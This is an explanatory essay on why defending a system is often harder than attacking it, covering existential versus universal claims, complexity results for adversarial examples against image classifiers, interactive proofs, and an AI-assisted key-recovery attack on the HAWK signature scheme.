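# Finding one threat versus ruling out all threats: is defense harder than attack?

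## The claim that defense must rule out everything

Security engineers, generals and people who study catastrophic risk commonly believe that defense is harder than attack. The usual reason, given in the University of Texas lecture slides *Why Security is Hard*, is that the defender must find and remove every flaw an attacker could use, while the attacker needs to find only one. A burglar, for example, needs one unlocked window, but the householder has to check every window and door. Many people think this holds however able the defender is, so that even a machine far cleverer than any human would be at a disadvantage when defending.

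Two formulas make the claim exact. Write W(x) for "attack x works against this system". The attacker's claim is

∃x W(x): there is an attack x that works.

The defender's claim is

∀x ¬W(x): for every attack x, x fails.

Logicians call the attacker's statement an existential claim, which a single example proves. The defender's statement is a universal claim, which a single counterexample refutes and no number of examples can prove. Saghir's April 2026 essay *The verification asymmetry* uses this distinction to explain why AI systems have improved faster at breaking into computers than at guarding them.

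Each formula is the negation of the other, so exactly one of them is true of any given system. Their logical form alone doesn't make either one more likely to be true, but proving each one requires different evidence.

### Three older versions

The most quoted version of this claim comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA). At 2.54 am on 12 October 1984, an IRA bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying with members of her cabinet (The National Archives, *The Brighton bomb*, 2014). The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher survived. In a statement afterwards, the IRA told her, "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always" (Irish Examiner, *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*).

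The arithmetic behind this claim is sound. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the target survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5 percent per attempt, the chance of surviving fifty attempts is about 8 percent. But the arithmetic leaves out the attacker's risk of being caught. The police caught the Brighton bomber, who went to prison, while Thatcher, his target, survived and died of a stroke in 2013.

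Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made a similar claim about software in his 1972 Turing Lecture to the ACM. He said testing can show very effectively that a program has bugs, but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Elsewhere, he allowed exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on his remark, describes one. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, a tester who tries them all has proved it correct. But there can be too many to try. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

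How hard it is to rule out every threat depends on the threat space, which is the set of all threats the defender's claim is meant to cover, whether or not anyone has listed them. The threat space for a three-digit bicycle lock has a thousand members, one for each combination, but nobody knows how to begin listing the members for "anything that could harm this country".

Both versions draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who based his account of science on this asymmetry in the 1930s. He wrote that statements about single cases can never prove a universal statement but can contradict it. One black swan disproves "all swans are white". Claims that something exists have the opposite problem, which matters just as much here. *Karl Popper*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, because even if there are none in one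 wood, there could be some in another.

### Why precautions pile up

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a warning that somebody will one day break into a system can be confirmed but never refuted. For example, a theft would confirm the prediction that a thief will guess a certain six-letter password, but no number of years without a theft would refute it, because the theft could still happen. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, admits to having used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and those years do not count against the prediction.

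Suppose a secure system is one that will never suffer a bad outcome. Watching a system fail shows that it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because it could always fail later. This makes it impossible to refute by observation a claim of the form "measure M is necessary for security", even if M is irrelevant to security, because doing so would require showing that a system without M is secure.

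"M is sufficient" can be tested, because one successful attack on somebody who has M refutes it. Herley notes how easily people slide from this claim to the untestable claim that M is necessary. A break-in at a firm without M is consistent with both, so people come to treat a measure that is merely enough to stop some attack as one that everybody must have, and no evidence can refute that.

The list of precautions can therefore only grow, because a new or merely conceivable attack can justify adding one, while no observation can justify removing one. Herley's main example is passwords. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. If this is treated as necessary, a user with a hundred accounts and random 40-bit passwords has to memorize 4,525 random bits: 4,000 for the passwords and the rest for which one goes where. That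 is equivalent to memorizing the first 1,362 places of pi. Nobody can rank the precautions by importance either, since each rests on its own untested assumption. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed widely over which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

Herley considers several ways around this problem. A defender can replace "secure" with a list of goals and check that the system meets them, but an attacker who uses a method outside the list still gets in. A defender can also prove a system secure from assumptions about the attacker. If one of these is that the attacker cannot do some computation, a successful attack will expose the mistake. But if the assumption is that the attacker has stolen the file of scrambled passwords, and no attacker ever does, nothing will show that it was wrong. Finally, a defender can claim only that a measure improves security. Herley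 compares such measures to lifeboats. Passengers have the same voyage with or without lifeboats unless the ship sinks, so equal outcomes do not show that lifeboats are useless. If an attack strikes one user in a million each year, a fair comparison requires watching millions of users for several years.

Herley recommends stating beforehand the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. In an interview with the IEEE, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), he said that experts had given mistaken password advice for decades because they had cut themselves off from this kind of feedback.

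The argument is valid, but it depends on security claims having no end date. The claim "Nobody will break into this system before next January" can be checked in January. Herley also acknowledges that the argument does not rule out proofs that a set of measures is sufficient. An organization can still drop a measure because it costs too much, but not because someone has observed a system to be safe without it. Herley has therefore shown that defenders can never use a lack of observed break-ins to decide when to stop adding measures, but has not shown that defenders lose.

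Saghir finds the same lack of feedback in the training of AI systems. An attacking program earns a clear reward when its exploit runs. When a defending program reports "all clear," developers can't tell at the time whether it is right or has missed an intruder. They can supply the missing signal by setting an attacking program against the defending one, since they then know what the attacker did. But the defender learns only about attacks that this attacker can produce, so showing that the defense is complete would require showing that the attacker is complete too.

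### Certificates, NP and coNP

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem needs, has sharper terms for this difference in evidence. A certificate is a piece of evidence that lets someone check an answer quickly without repeating the search for it. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y),

where x and y can each be true or false. Does any choice make the whole formula true? Yes: make both true. That choice is a certificate, and a reader can check it against the three brackets in a few seconds. Now add a fourth bracket, (not x or not y). No choice works any longer, and the obvious way to show this is to try all four. With 300 variables there are more choices than atoms in the observable universe.

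NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. "Does some choice make this formula true?" is in NP. "Does every choice make it false?" is in coNP, because a choice that makes the formula true is a short certificate for "no", while a "yes" may have none. If each choice represents an attack, the first question is the attacker's and the second is the defender's. Complexity theorists have long conjectured that the two classes differ, which would mean that in any proof system, some true claims of the form "every choice makes this formula false" have no short certificate.

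Some do have one, however, such as the formula with four brackets. Its first two brackets together force y to be true and its last two force y to be false. Those two steps rule out every assignment, so Saghir goes too far in calling a universal claim one that "nobody can check". A certificate can also be easy to check but very hard to find, for attackers as well as defenders. Establishing how much work either side faces in a particular setting takes hardness theorems, such as those for image classifiers.

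### What each side pays

The formulas don't account for cost. People who study war do so with the offense-defense balance, which compares the effectiveness of spending on attack with that of spending on defense in a given kind of conflict. For land war, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the ratio of what the attacker must spend to take territory to what the defender's forces cost. The balance changes with technology. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, recalls that the machine gun gave defense the advantage in the First World War and that the tank had returned it to offense by the Second. Defense was cheaper in 1916 even though, as with any defense, the attacker needed to breach the trench line at only one point while the defender had to hold all of it.

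Anderson thought that software was different, and offered a model to show why. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, an attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, who defends the system for the army, tests for 10 million hours a year and finds about 10,000 bugs, so the chance that he finds Paddy's bug in a given year is about 1 percent. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, ten times what the stated rates imply.) Even with 10,000 times Paddy's testing hours, Brian would need about 300 years to be 95 percent sure of having found that one bug.

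This result depends on the program having a million bugs. With only a hundred such bugs, Paddy could expect to test for ten thousand years before finding one. Whether real software is closer to the first case or the second is a question of fact, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the answer can also change as both sides spend more.

### What "ruling out" can mean

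The claim that a defender must rule out every threat can mean any of four things. One example of such a defender is an engineer who has to declare a possibly mined field safe.

The engineer might prove that the field contains no mines, for example because it is a sheet of unbroken rock in which nobody could have buried anything. That conclusion is certain as long as the premises are true. Or the engineer might sweep the ground with detectors until almost every mine is out. The result is then a degree of completeness, meaning the share of the mines found, and the engineer may have a good estimate of how many are left without knowing where they are.

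The engineer could also cap the probability without looking for mines. If cattle have crossed the field a thousand times along effectively random paths and nothing has exploded, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that the risk per crossing is below about 0.3 percent. A bounding argument caps the probability of a whole class of hazards in this way, without listing its members. Lastly, the engineer could leave the mines alone and cross in a vehicle that survives the blast, which is like being able to stop whatever threat appears.

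Only the proof establishes the defender's formula as written. A search or a cap leaves residual risk, the risk that remains once the defender has dealt with everything found. With the armored vehicle, the engineer must still show a universal claim, that no mine in the field is too big for the vehicle, but this is sometimes far easier to show than the original claim.

### Nature and adversaries

The thousand crossings are good evidence about mines scattered at random decades ago, but poor evidence about new mines that an enemy has laid beside the cattle's path after watching where they walk.

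Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe an engineer who guards against random faults as programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. They describe one who guards against an intelligent enemy as programming Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that engineers have built many systems that withstand random faults, but calls security "another matter entirely".

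Anderson and Needham's evidence comes from cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of perhaps two to five messages by which computers establish who they are talking to. Although these protocols are so short and experts had studied them closely, a serious flaw in one well-known protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for seventeen. In the second protocol, an intruder could sit between two parties and relay their messages, much as a novice can beat a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two of them at once and passing each one's moves to the other. Putting the parties' names into the messages fixed the flaw.

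If a defense covers all but a millionth of the threat space, a natural hazard that strikes at random hits the gap about once in a million times, but an adversary who has found the gap hits it every time. A defender can therefore tolerate a small gap against natural hazards, and a near-complete search or an upper bound on the probability of a hit may be enough. The size of the gap matters less against an adversary than how hard it is to find.

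Defenders can deter adversaries, but not natural hazards. Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, observes that people cannot control how often earthquakes, thunderstorms and stray particles strike, whereas attacks respond to incentives. A defender can make an attack expensive or arrest the attacker.

Those who doubt that defense is harder have three main replies. Defenders can layer their defenses, so that an attacker who gets through one meets another. They can restrict the range of possible threats, as Dijkstra urged programmers to do by writing only programs simple enough for a person to reason about. They can also monitor or bound hazards without first listing them.

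## Image classifiers: what complexity theory says about attack and defense

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture a label, such as "7" for a scan of a handwritten seven. An attacker can often make the program give a different label by changing the brightness of some pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have proposed many defenses, and other researchers have broken one after another. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) offers a mathematical explanation, proving that building a classifier that nobody can fool is, in the worst case, a harder kind of problem than fooling one.

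Their setting gives both sides' claims an exact meaning. Fix a classifier f, a picture x and a distance ε. The attacker's claim is

∃x′ within ε of x: f(x′) ≠ f(x),

and the defender's claim is

∀x′ within ε of x: f(x′) = f(x).

A classifier is robust at x if the defender's claim is true. The threat space is finite because a computer stores each pixel with limited precision, but it is enormous. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If the attacker may leave each pixel unchanged or make it one step brighter or darker, there are about 10³⁷⁴ possible images.

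The theorems concern ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network. These networks use only addition, multiplication by constants, and the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Hiding a formula in a network

Marro and Lombardi first prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The problem is in NP because the altered picture is a certificate that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and running the network on it once.

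To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Marro and Lombardi turn logical formulas into networks. With 0 for false and 1 for true, 1 − x computes "not x", ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) computes "x or y". A network built from these pieces can evaluate any formula. Marro and Lombardi use slightly different expressions, and the one they print for "or" gives 1 even when both inputs are 0, an error that is easy to fix.

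The original picture in the construction is gray, with every pixel at ½, and the attacker may change each pixel to any value between 0 and 1. The picture has one pixel for each variable in the formula. A pixel brighter than ½ counts as true, and any other pixel counts as false. The network labels the gray picture 0. It labels any other picture 1 if the pixels make the formula true, and 0 if they don't.

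The earlier formula, (x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y), is true only when x and y are both true. The picture for its network has two gray pixels, and an attacker who turns both white changes the label to 1. If (not x or not y) is added to the formula, no picture gets the label 1, so the network is robust. A fast method for finding adversarial examples in every ReLU network could therefore quickly decide whether any given formula can be true, and so quickly solve every problem in NP. Turning gray pixels white is a large change, but the same argument works with changes too small to see if the network first magnifies tiny departures from gray.

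For a trained network, deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete. Both the attacker's search and the defender's proof are therefore hard.

### Choosing weights that survive every attack

A defender usually wants to build a robust network, as well as to check one. That means choosing the network's weights, the constants by which it multiplies. The defender's question becomes

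∃θ ∀x′ within ε of x: f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x),

or "is there a setting θ of the weights such that every attack fails?"

Questions of this form make up the class Σ2P, whose problems ask whether there is some short y such that, for every short z, the pair y and z passes a quick test. Equivalently, a problem is in Σ2P if its "yes" answers have short certificates that a checker could verify quickly with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. Complexity theorists conjecture that some of these problems are harder than anything in NP, and that even a defender with an oracle could not always solve them quickly.

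Marro and Lombardi prove that choosing robust weights is Σ2P-complete, even if the network has to be robust at only one picture. They use the same construction, but the weights encode the variables that the defender sets and the pixels encode those that the attacker sets. In the earlier formula with three brackets, the defender would set x and the attacker would set y. If the defender makes x true, the attacker makes y true and the label changes. If the defender makes x false, the attacker has no winning reply, because (x or y) requires y to be true and (x or not y) requires it to be false. With hundreds of variables on each side, the defender has to find a choice that leaves no winning reply, and even checking one candidate is coNP-complete.

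The theorem needs a rule about which weights are allowed. Without one, a defender could set every weight to zero, and the network would give every picture the same label, making it impossible to fool but useless. The proof requires each adjustable weight to be 0 or 1. In practice, the defender has to keep the network accurate, which can conflict with making it robust. Marro and Lombardi trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The networks labeled 48 to 56 percent of the photographs correctly after ordinary training, and 45 to 51 percent after training against adversarial examples.

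Defense is thus harder because the defender moves first. The defender has to choose among all possible networks and anticipate every attack, while the attacker faces one finished network.

A problem about placing guards has the same structure. In *A Note on the Complexity of Defensive Domination*, Chaplick, Gutowski and Krawczyk (2025) consider a set of places joined by roads. The defender stations a limited number of guards, at most one in each place. The attacker then strikes up to k places at once, and each guard can deal with one strike, in the guard's own place or a neighboring one. The attacker wins by striking a group of places that outnumbers the guards within reach. Ekim, Farley and Proskurowski had already shown that finding such a group is NP-complete and that confirming there is none is coNP-complete. Chaplick and colleagues prove that deciding whether some placement withstands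 every attack is Σ2P-complete.

Some versions of this problem are much easier. If k is fixed at three, say, the defender can list every possible attack, and the problem drops to NP. If the roads form a tree or a ring, a computer can solve it quickly.

Giving the attacker more freedom can make the defender's problem computationally easier. Suppose the attacker has k strikes and may use them all on the same place. The defender then needs k guards within reach of every place, and that many guards are also enough to stop any other attack. Checking a placement therefore only requires counting the guards near each place. *Continuous Defensive Domination Problems* (Grüne and Janßen, 2026) shows that this lowers the complexity of choosing a placement from Σ2P to NP, and finds a similar drop when the attacker may strike anywhere along a road. Allowing more attacks may mean the defender needs more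 guards, but it can also create a simple worst-case attack, such that any defense against it stops all the others.

### Letting the defender move last

Marro and Lombardi's theorem applies to defenses that a developer fixes during training. They also describe a defense, Counter-Attack, that runs an adversarial attack on each picture as it arrives. The attack searches all pictures within distance ε of the new one for one that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, the program withholds its answer and passes the new picture to a slower but more reliable judge, such as a person.

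This works because distance is the same in both directions. Suppose an attacker alters a genuine seven by at most ε and the network labels the result "1". The genuine seven is within ε of the altered picture and has a different label, so an exact search of that neighborhood must find a disagreement. The program then flags the altered picture, so the attack fails.

An attacker can still try a change larger than ε, but must now find a picture that has the wrong label and whose neighbors within ε all share that label. This problem has the Σ2P form "there is a picture such that every neighbor agrees with it," and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ2P-complete. The defender now has the easier problem, because running the defense takes only an ordinary attack, which is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP).

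This defense requires solving an NP-hard problem for every incoming picture, including unaltered ones. The program also flags unaltered pictures that lie close to the boundary between two labels, and it would flag every picture if the network were robust nowhere. Marro and Lombardi expect that an attacker who may change a picture by much more than ε can usually fool the defense easily.

They tested whether quick, inexact attacks could replace the exact search. On about 2,250 pictures from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran seven quick methods and an exact solver against networks with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The work took about 45,000 core-hours. Even so, they left out 12 percent of the results for MNIST and 16 percent for CIFAR-10 because the solver had not found the exact answer. In the rest, the nearest adversarial example that the quick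 methods found was on average 2 to 5 percent farther away than the true nearest one.

A defender could therefore run the quick methods and add a safety margin. However, nobody had chosen these pictures to defeat the quick methods, and an attacker would look for the pictures on which those methods do worst. An inexact search may also find no attack when one exists.

### The same search answers both questions

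A program that can decide whether an adversarial example exists for any network and picture can also decide, in the same time, whether the network is robust on that picture, because one answer is the opposite of the other. In an exhaustive search, the attacker's only advantage is being able to stop at the first success. Ruling out every combination of a three-digit lock takes 1,000 tries, while finding the only one that opens it takes about 500 on average. If nine combinations open it, finding one takes about 100. The attacker's advantage therefore grows with the number of attacks that work.

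A result from October 2026 shows that the same search can serve attacker and defender equally well. The exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999, held that deciding whether a formula with n variables can be made true takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI announced a proof that this is false. The proof gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of order n·log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the choices of variable values that make the formula true. The defender needs to show that this count is zero, which takes the algorithm no longer than finding any other count. Many other hardness results relied on the hypothesis, so the episode is also a warning against relying on an unproved claim that some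 search must be slow.

A successful attacker can show other people the attack, but a defender whose search found nothing can show them only the program's report of that result, or a record of everything the program did.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how large the difference can be. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is to color each whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one color. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825. A coloring of the first 7,824 numbers fits in under a kilobyte, and a computer can check it in a second. But finding it was hard, and the best previous coloring stopped at 7,664.

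To rule out every coloring up to 7,825, Heule and colleagues wrote the problem as a logical formula, which they simplified to 3,745 variables. They split it into a million cases, and split those again into billions. A cluster with 800 cores processed them in about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times the size of the coloring. They published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can rebuild the full proof.

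Checking such a proof can take longer than finding it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run of the problem in which producing the proof took 508 days of processor time, converting it to a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The extra work was worthwhile because the checking program was formally verified, so a reader no longer has to trust the much more complicated program that did the search, but must still trust that the formula expresses the problem about triples correctly.

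None of this shows that the 7,825 result has no short proof. Somebody may find one tomorrow, even if NP and coNP differ.

Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If P equaled NP, then NP would equal coNP, because a fast program that answers a question also answers its opposite. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 3, 2026), Fortnow and Gasarch called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics.

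AI systems have recently solved many other problems in the field. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, but *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that none of them brought P versus NP any closer. In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes this as the answer to an algebraic analog of P versus NP for computations that only add and multiply. The gap in short certificates between attacker and defender remains a conjecture.

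### Convincing a weak checker

In an interactive proof, a checker with very little computing power asks randomly chosen questions of a prover with unlimited computing power. A short exchange of this kind can establish a universal claim that has no known short certificate.

The method turns the formula into arithmetic by replacing each bracket with an expression that equals 1 when the bracket is true and 0 when it is false. For example, (x or y) becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Multiplying these expressions together gives a polynomial P(x, y), which equals 1 for each choice that makes the whole formula true and 0 for every other choice. No choice works exactly when P adds up to 0 over all the choices.

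With hundreds of variables, the checker cannot do this addition, but the prover can. For the formula with four brackets, which no choice makes true, the prover adds up P over the values of y only and sends the checker the resulting polynomial in x, 2x(1 − x). The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 0 both times, and confirms that these add up to the claimed total of 0. The checker then replaces x with a random number, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives −40, so the prover now has to show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −40, which is the same kind of claim with one fewer variable.

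The prover sends P(5, y) as a polynomial in y. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, both −20, add up to −40, then picks another random number, say 3. No variables are left, so the checker can work out P(5, 3) from the four brackets alone and gets 14,014. If the prover's polynomial gives the same number at y = 3, the checker accepts the claim.

Now suppose some choice makes the formula true, but the prover claims that none does. The honest polynomial would fail the test at 0 and 1, so the prover must send a different one. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a number picked at random almost certainly falls where they disagree. That leaves the prover with a new false claim about fewer variables, and at the end the checker computes the true value and discovers the lie. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,200 brackets, if the checker draws from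 about 10¹⁸ numbers, a false claim gets through less than once in a trillion attempts.

The method extends well beyond such formulas. The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Fortnow cites, shows that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include every problem in coNP and Σ2P. A sufficiently powerful defender could therefore convince a regulator with only a laptop that a network has no adversarial example near a given picture. But the defender would still have to do the enormous calculation, and the regulator would be only almost certain of the result. The regulator would also have to take part in the exchange, because a recording would not convince anyone who suspects that the defender knew the questions in advance.

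### Programs without limits

The results so far apply to attacks of limited size that a checker can test quickly. Without those limits, the defender's task is provably harder. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly classify every program as a virus or harmless.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a perfect detector existed. Somebody could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. If the detector answers "virus", the program does nothing, and if it answers "harmless", the program copies itself into other files, so the detector is wrong either way.

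Here the difference in evidence between the two sides has been proved, not just conjectured. If a program will eventually spread, running it for long enough will confirm this, but no general method can confirm every case in which a program will never spread.

The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program. A detector can still catch every virus if it is allowed some false alarms, for example by rejecting every program it can't prove harmless. Engineers can also prove that a particular program is free of a certain kind of flaw, as they have done for the seL4 operating-system kernel.

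### Do worst cases matter?

All the hardness results for classifiers concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi's proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas, and they acknowledge that they did not consider how likely such networks are in practice. They still think the theorem helps explain why defenses keep failing, because Σ2P-complete problems in logic are much harder to solve in practice than NP-complete ones.

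Attacking a network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet with less demanding settings Marro and Lombardi's seven quick attacks took about eight hours in total on one desktop computer and came close to the best possible results. Worst-case hardness did little to stop these attacks, so it may not be what stops the defenders. They also mention simpler disadvantages of defending that could explain the same record. An attacker can study the finished classifier by sending it pictures and can concentrate on one picture at a time, while the defender has to protect many pictures without losing much accuracy.

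In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern makes the general case against inferring practical limits from complexity classes. Some people argue that powerful AI would achieve little more than humans do because most interesting problems are in hard classes. Gwern replies that hardness theorems are about exact answers to every case of a problem, which people rarely need. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is NP-hard, yet programs have found the best route through 85,900 cities and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the best. The theorems also ignore constant factors, so two machines can face the same theoretical limit while one runs a million times faster. Gwern concludes that complexity classes "offer little guidance about the capabilities of humans, AIs, or other agents".

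Universal claims can also be easy to prove in practice. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Rintanen, whose planning program proved that one scheduling problem had no solution within a certain number of steps. The formula encoding that problem had 1.12 million variables, about 300 times as many as the Pythagorean one. The structure of a threat space can matter far more than its size. Fortnow (2026) comes close to Gwern's view in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, remarking that few practical problems apart from breaking codes would still require P to equal NP.

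*Complexity no bar to AI*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, includes the reply that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. That is reasonable, but it would not show that a theorem about exact answers in the worst case is a good guide.

The ways around computational hardness that Gwern describes work less well against an adversary. A delivery company loses almost nothing if its route is 0.05 percent too long, but an adversary will aim for any small gap a defense leaves. Good average performance also doesn't protect a defender if the attacker can choose the case. Quicksort, a method for putting lists in order, is usually faster than merge sort but very slow on certain lists, and Gwern notes that an attacker who can choose the lists can use this to overload a computer.

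But in Marro and Lombardi's theorem the defender picks the network, and doesn't have to pick one of the hard ones, while the attacker picks only the picture. Marro and Lombardi cite work by Awasthi and colleagues, who give a fast algorithm for a simple kind of classifier based on degree-two polynomials. The algorithm either proves that the classifier is robust or finds an adversarial example. A defender can also make the attacker's problem the hard one, as cryptographers do. In a scheme by Garg and colleagues, which Marro and Lombardi also cite, every input must carry a valid cryptographic signature, so an attacker with limited computing power cannot produce an altered input that the system will accept.

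## The HAWK signature scheme: what two years without an attack showed

A defense built on digital signatures is only as strong as the signature scheme. In such a scheme, each signer makes signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. Browsers use such signatures to confirm that they have reached a genuine website. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, wants signatures to be "existentially unforgeable", a requirement quoted in the discussion under NIST's *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (2024). This means that an attacker who can obtain valid signatures on any messages they like still cannot produce one on a new message.

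No scheme can keep this promise against an attacker with unlimited time, who could try every possible private key. The promise therefore covers only feasible algorithms:

∀A: if algorithm A runs in a feasible time, A does not forge a signature, except by an absurdly lucky guess.

Proving a signature scheme secure would mean showing that no program anyone could write can break it in a practical amount of time. Nobody has proved this for any practical scheme. An attacker who guesses a private key can quickly check it against the public key, so if P equaled NP, a fast program could find the key. A proof of security would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. Cryptographers instead assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and their main evidence is that capable people have tried to solve it and failed.

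### From candidate standard to withdrawal

Ten cryptographers submitted the HAWK scheme to NIST in June 2023. NIST had asked for signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers, which could break most schemes now in use. HAWK relies on a puzzle about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The public key describes a simple square grid in a way that hides its shape, and the private key undoes the disguise. In HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, the grid has 1,024 dimensions.

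NIST began with 40 candidates and cut them to 14 in October 2024. On May 14, 2026, its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced the nine that remained, including HAWK. Less than eleven weeks later, on July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much faster way to compute a HAWK private key from the public key. The model worked with one researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

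Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. Anthropic said HAWK had survived two years of expert review, though by the dates on the Hawk website, it was nearly three. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so no software had to change.

### What halving the key strength means

Suppose the only way to break a scheme is to try every key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a machine that tries a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The same machine would take seven months for a 64-bit key. Halving the number of bits reduces the attacker's work to its square root.

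The best attacks on HAWK search for short steps between points of a lattice, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The new attack roughly halves the number of dimensions to search. Straznickas and Weis's paper describing the attack, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimates how many elementary computing operations it needs.

| Version | Designers' estimate | New attack, from a proven bound | New attack, heuristic estimate |
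|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 2¹⁴⁶ |

Only the heuristic figures come close to half. Both versions remain impractical to attack. The designers had also published a weaker version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers, and Anthropic estimated the work needed to break it at 2³⁸, down from 2⁶⁴. Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 private keys, each in a few hours on a single server.

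### How much a failed search proves

Herley is right that years without a break-in can never refute a warning that one will come. They can still make it less probable, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that a feasible attack exists. Let d be the probability that the searchers would find it if it did. If they find nothing, the probability that an attack exists becomes

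p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 50 percent. A failed search then lowers the probability that an attack exists to 9 percent if d is 90 percent, but only to 44 percent if d is 20 percent. The formula does not include the length of the search, so two years of review matter only if they raise d.

When a stronger searcher finds an attack that earlier reviewers missed, similar reviews of other schemes can become weaker evidence of safety. Suppose another scheme has had the same kind of review as HAWK, and its users took d to be 90 percent. After learning that HAWK's reviewers missed an attack that a machine found in 60 hours, they lower d to 50 percent. Their estimate of the probability that their own scheme has a feasible attack rises from 9 to 33 percent, although nobody has discovered anything new about that scheme.

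There were reasons to doubt a high value of d for HAWK before July. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in a paper also titled *HAWK*, had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could halve the scheme's security bits. An attacker still had to find such a symmetry, but van Gent now thinks that only "one modest step" was missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and argues that too few people have ever studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

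Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". These near misses were weak evidence of safety because researchers were learning from them, even though cryptographers usually gain confidence in a scheme with each attack it survives. Pulles, another designer, had written in slides that HAWK "dodged two bullets", meaning that known methods solved problems closely related to the one HAWK relies on but failed on HAWK because of technical details.

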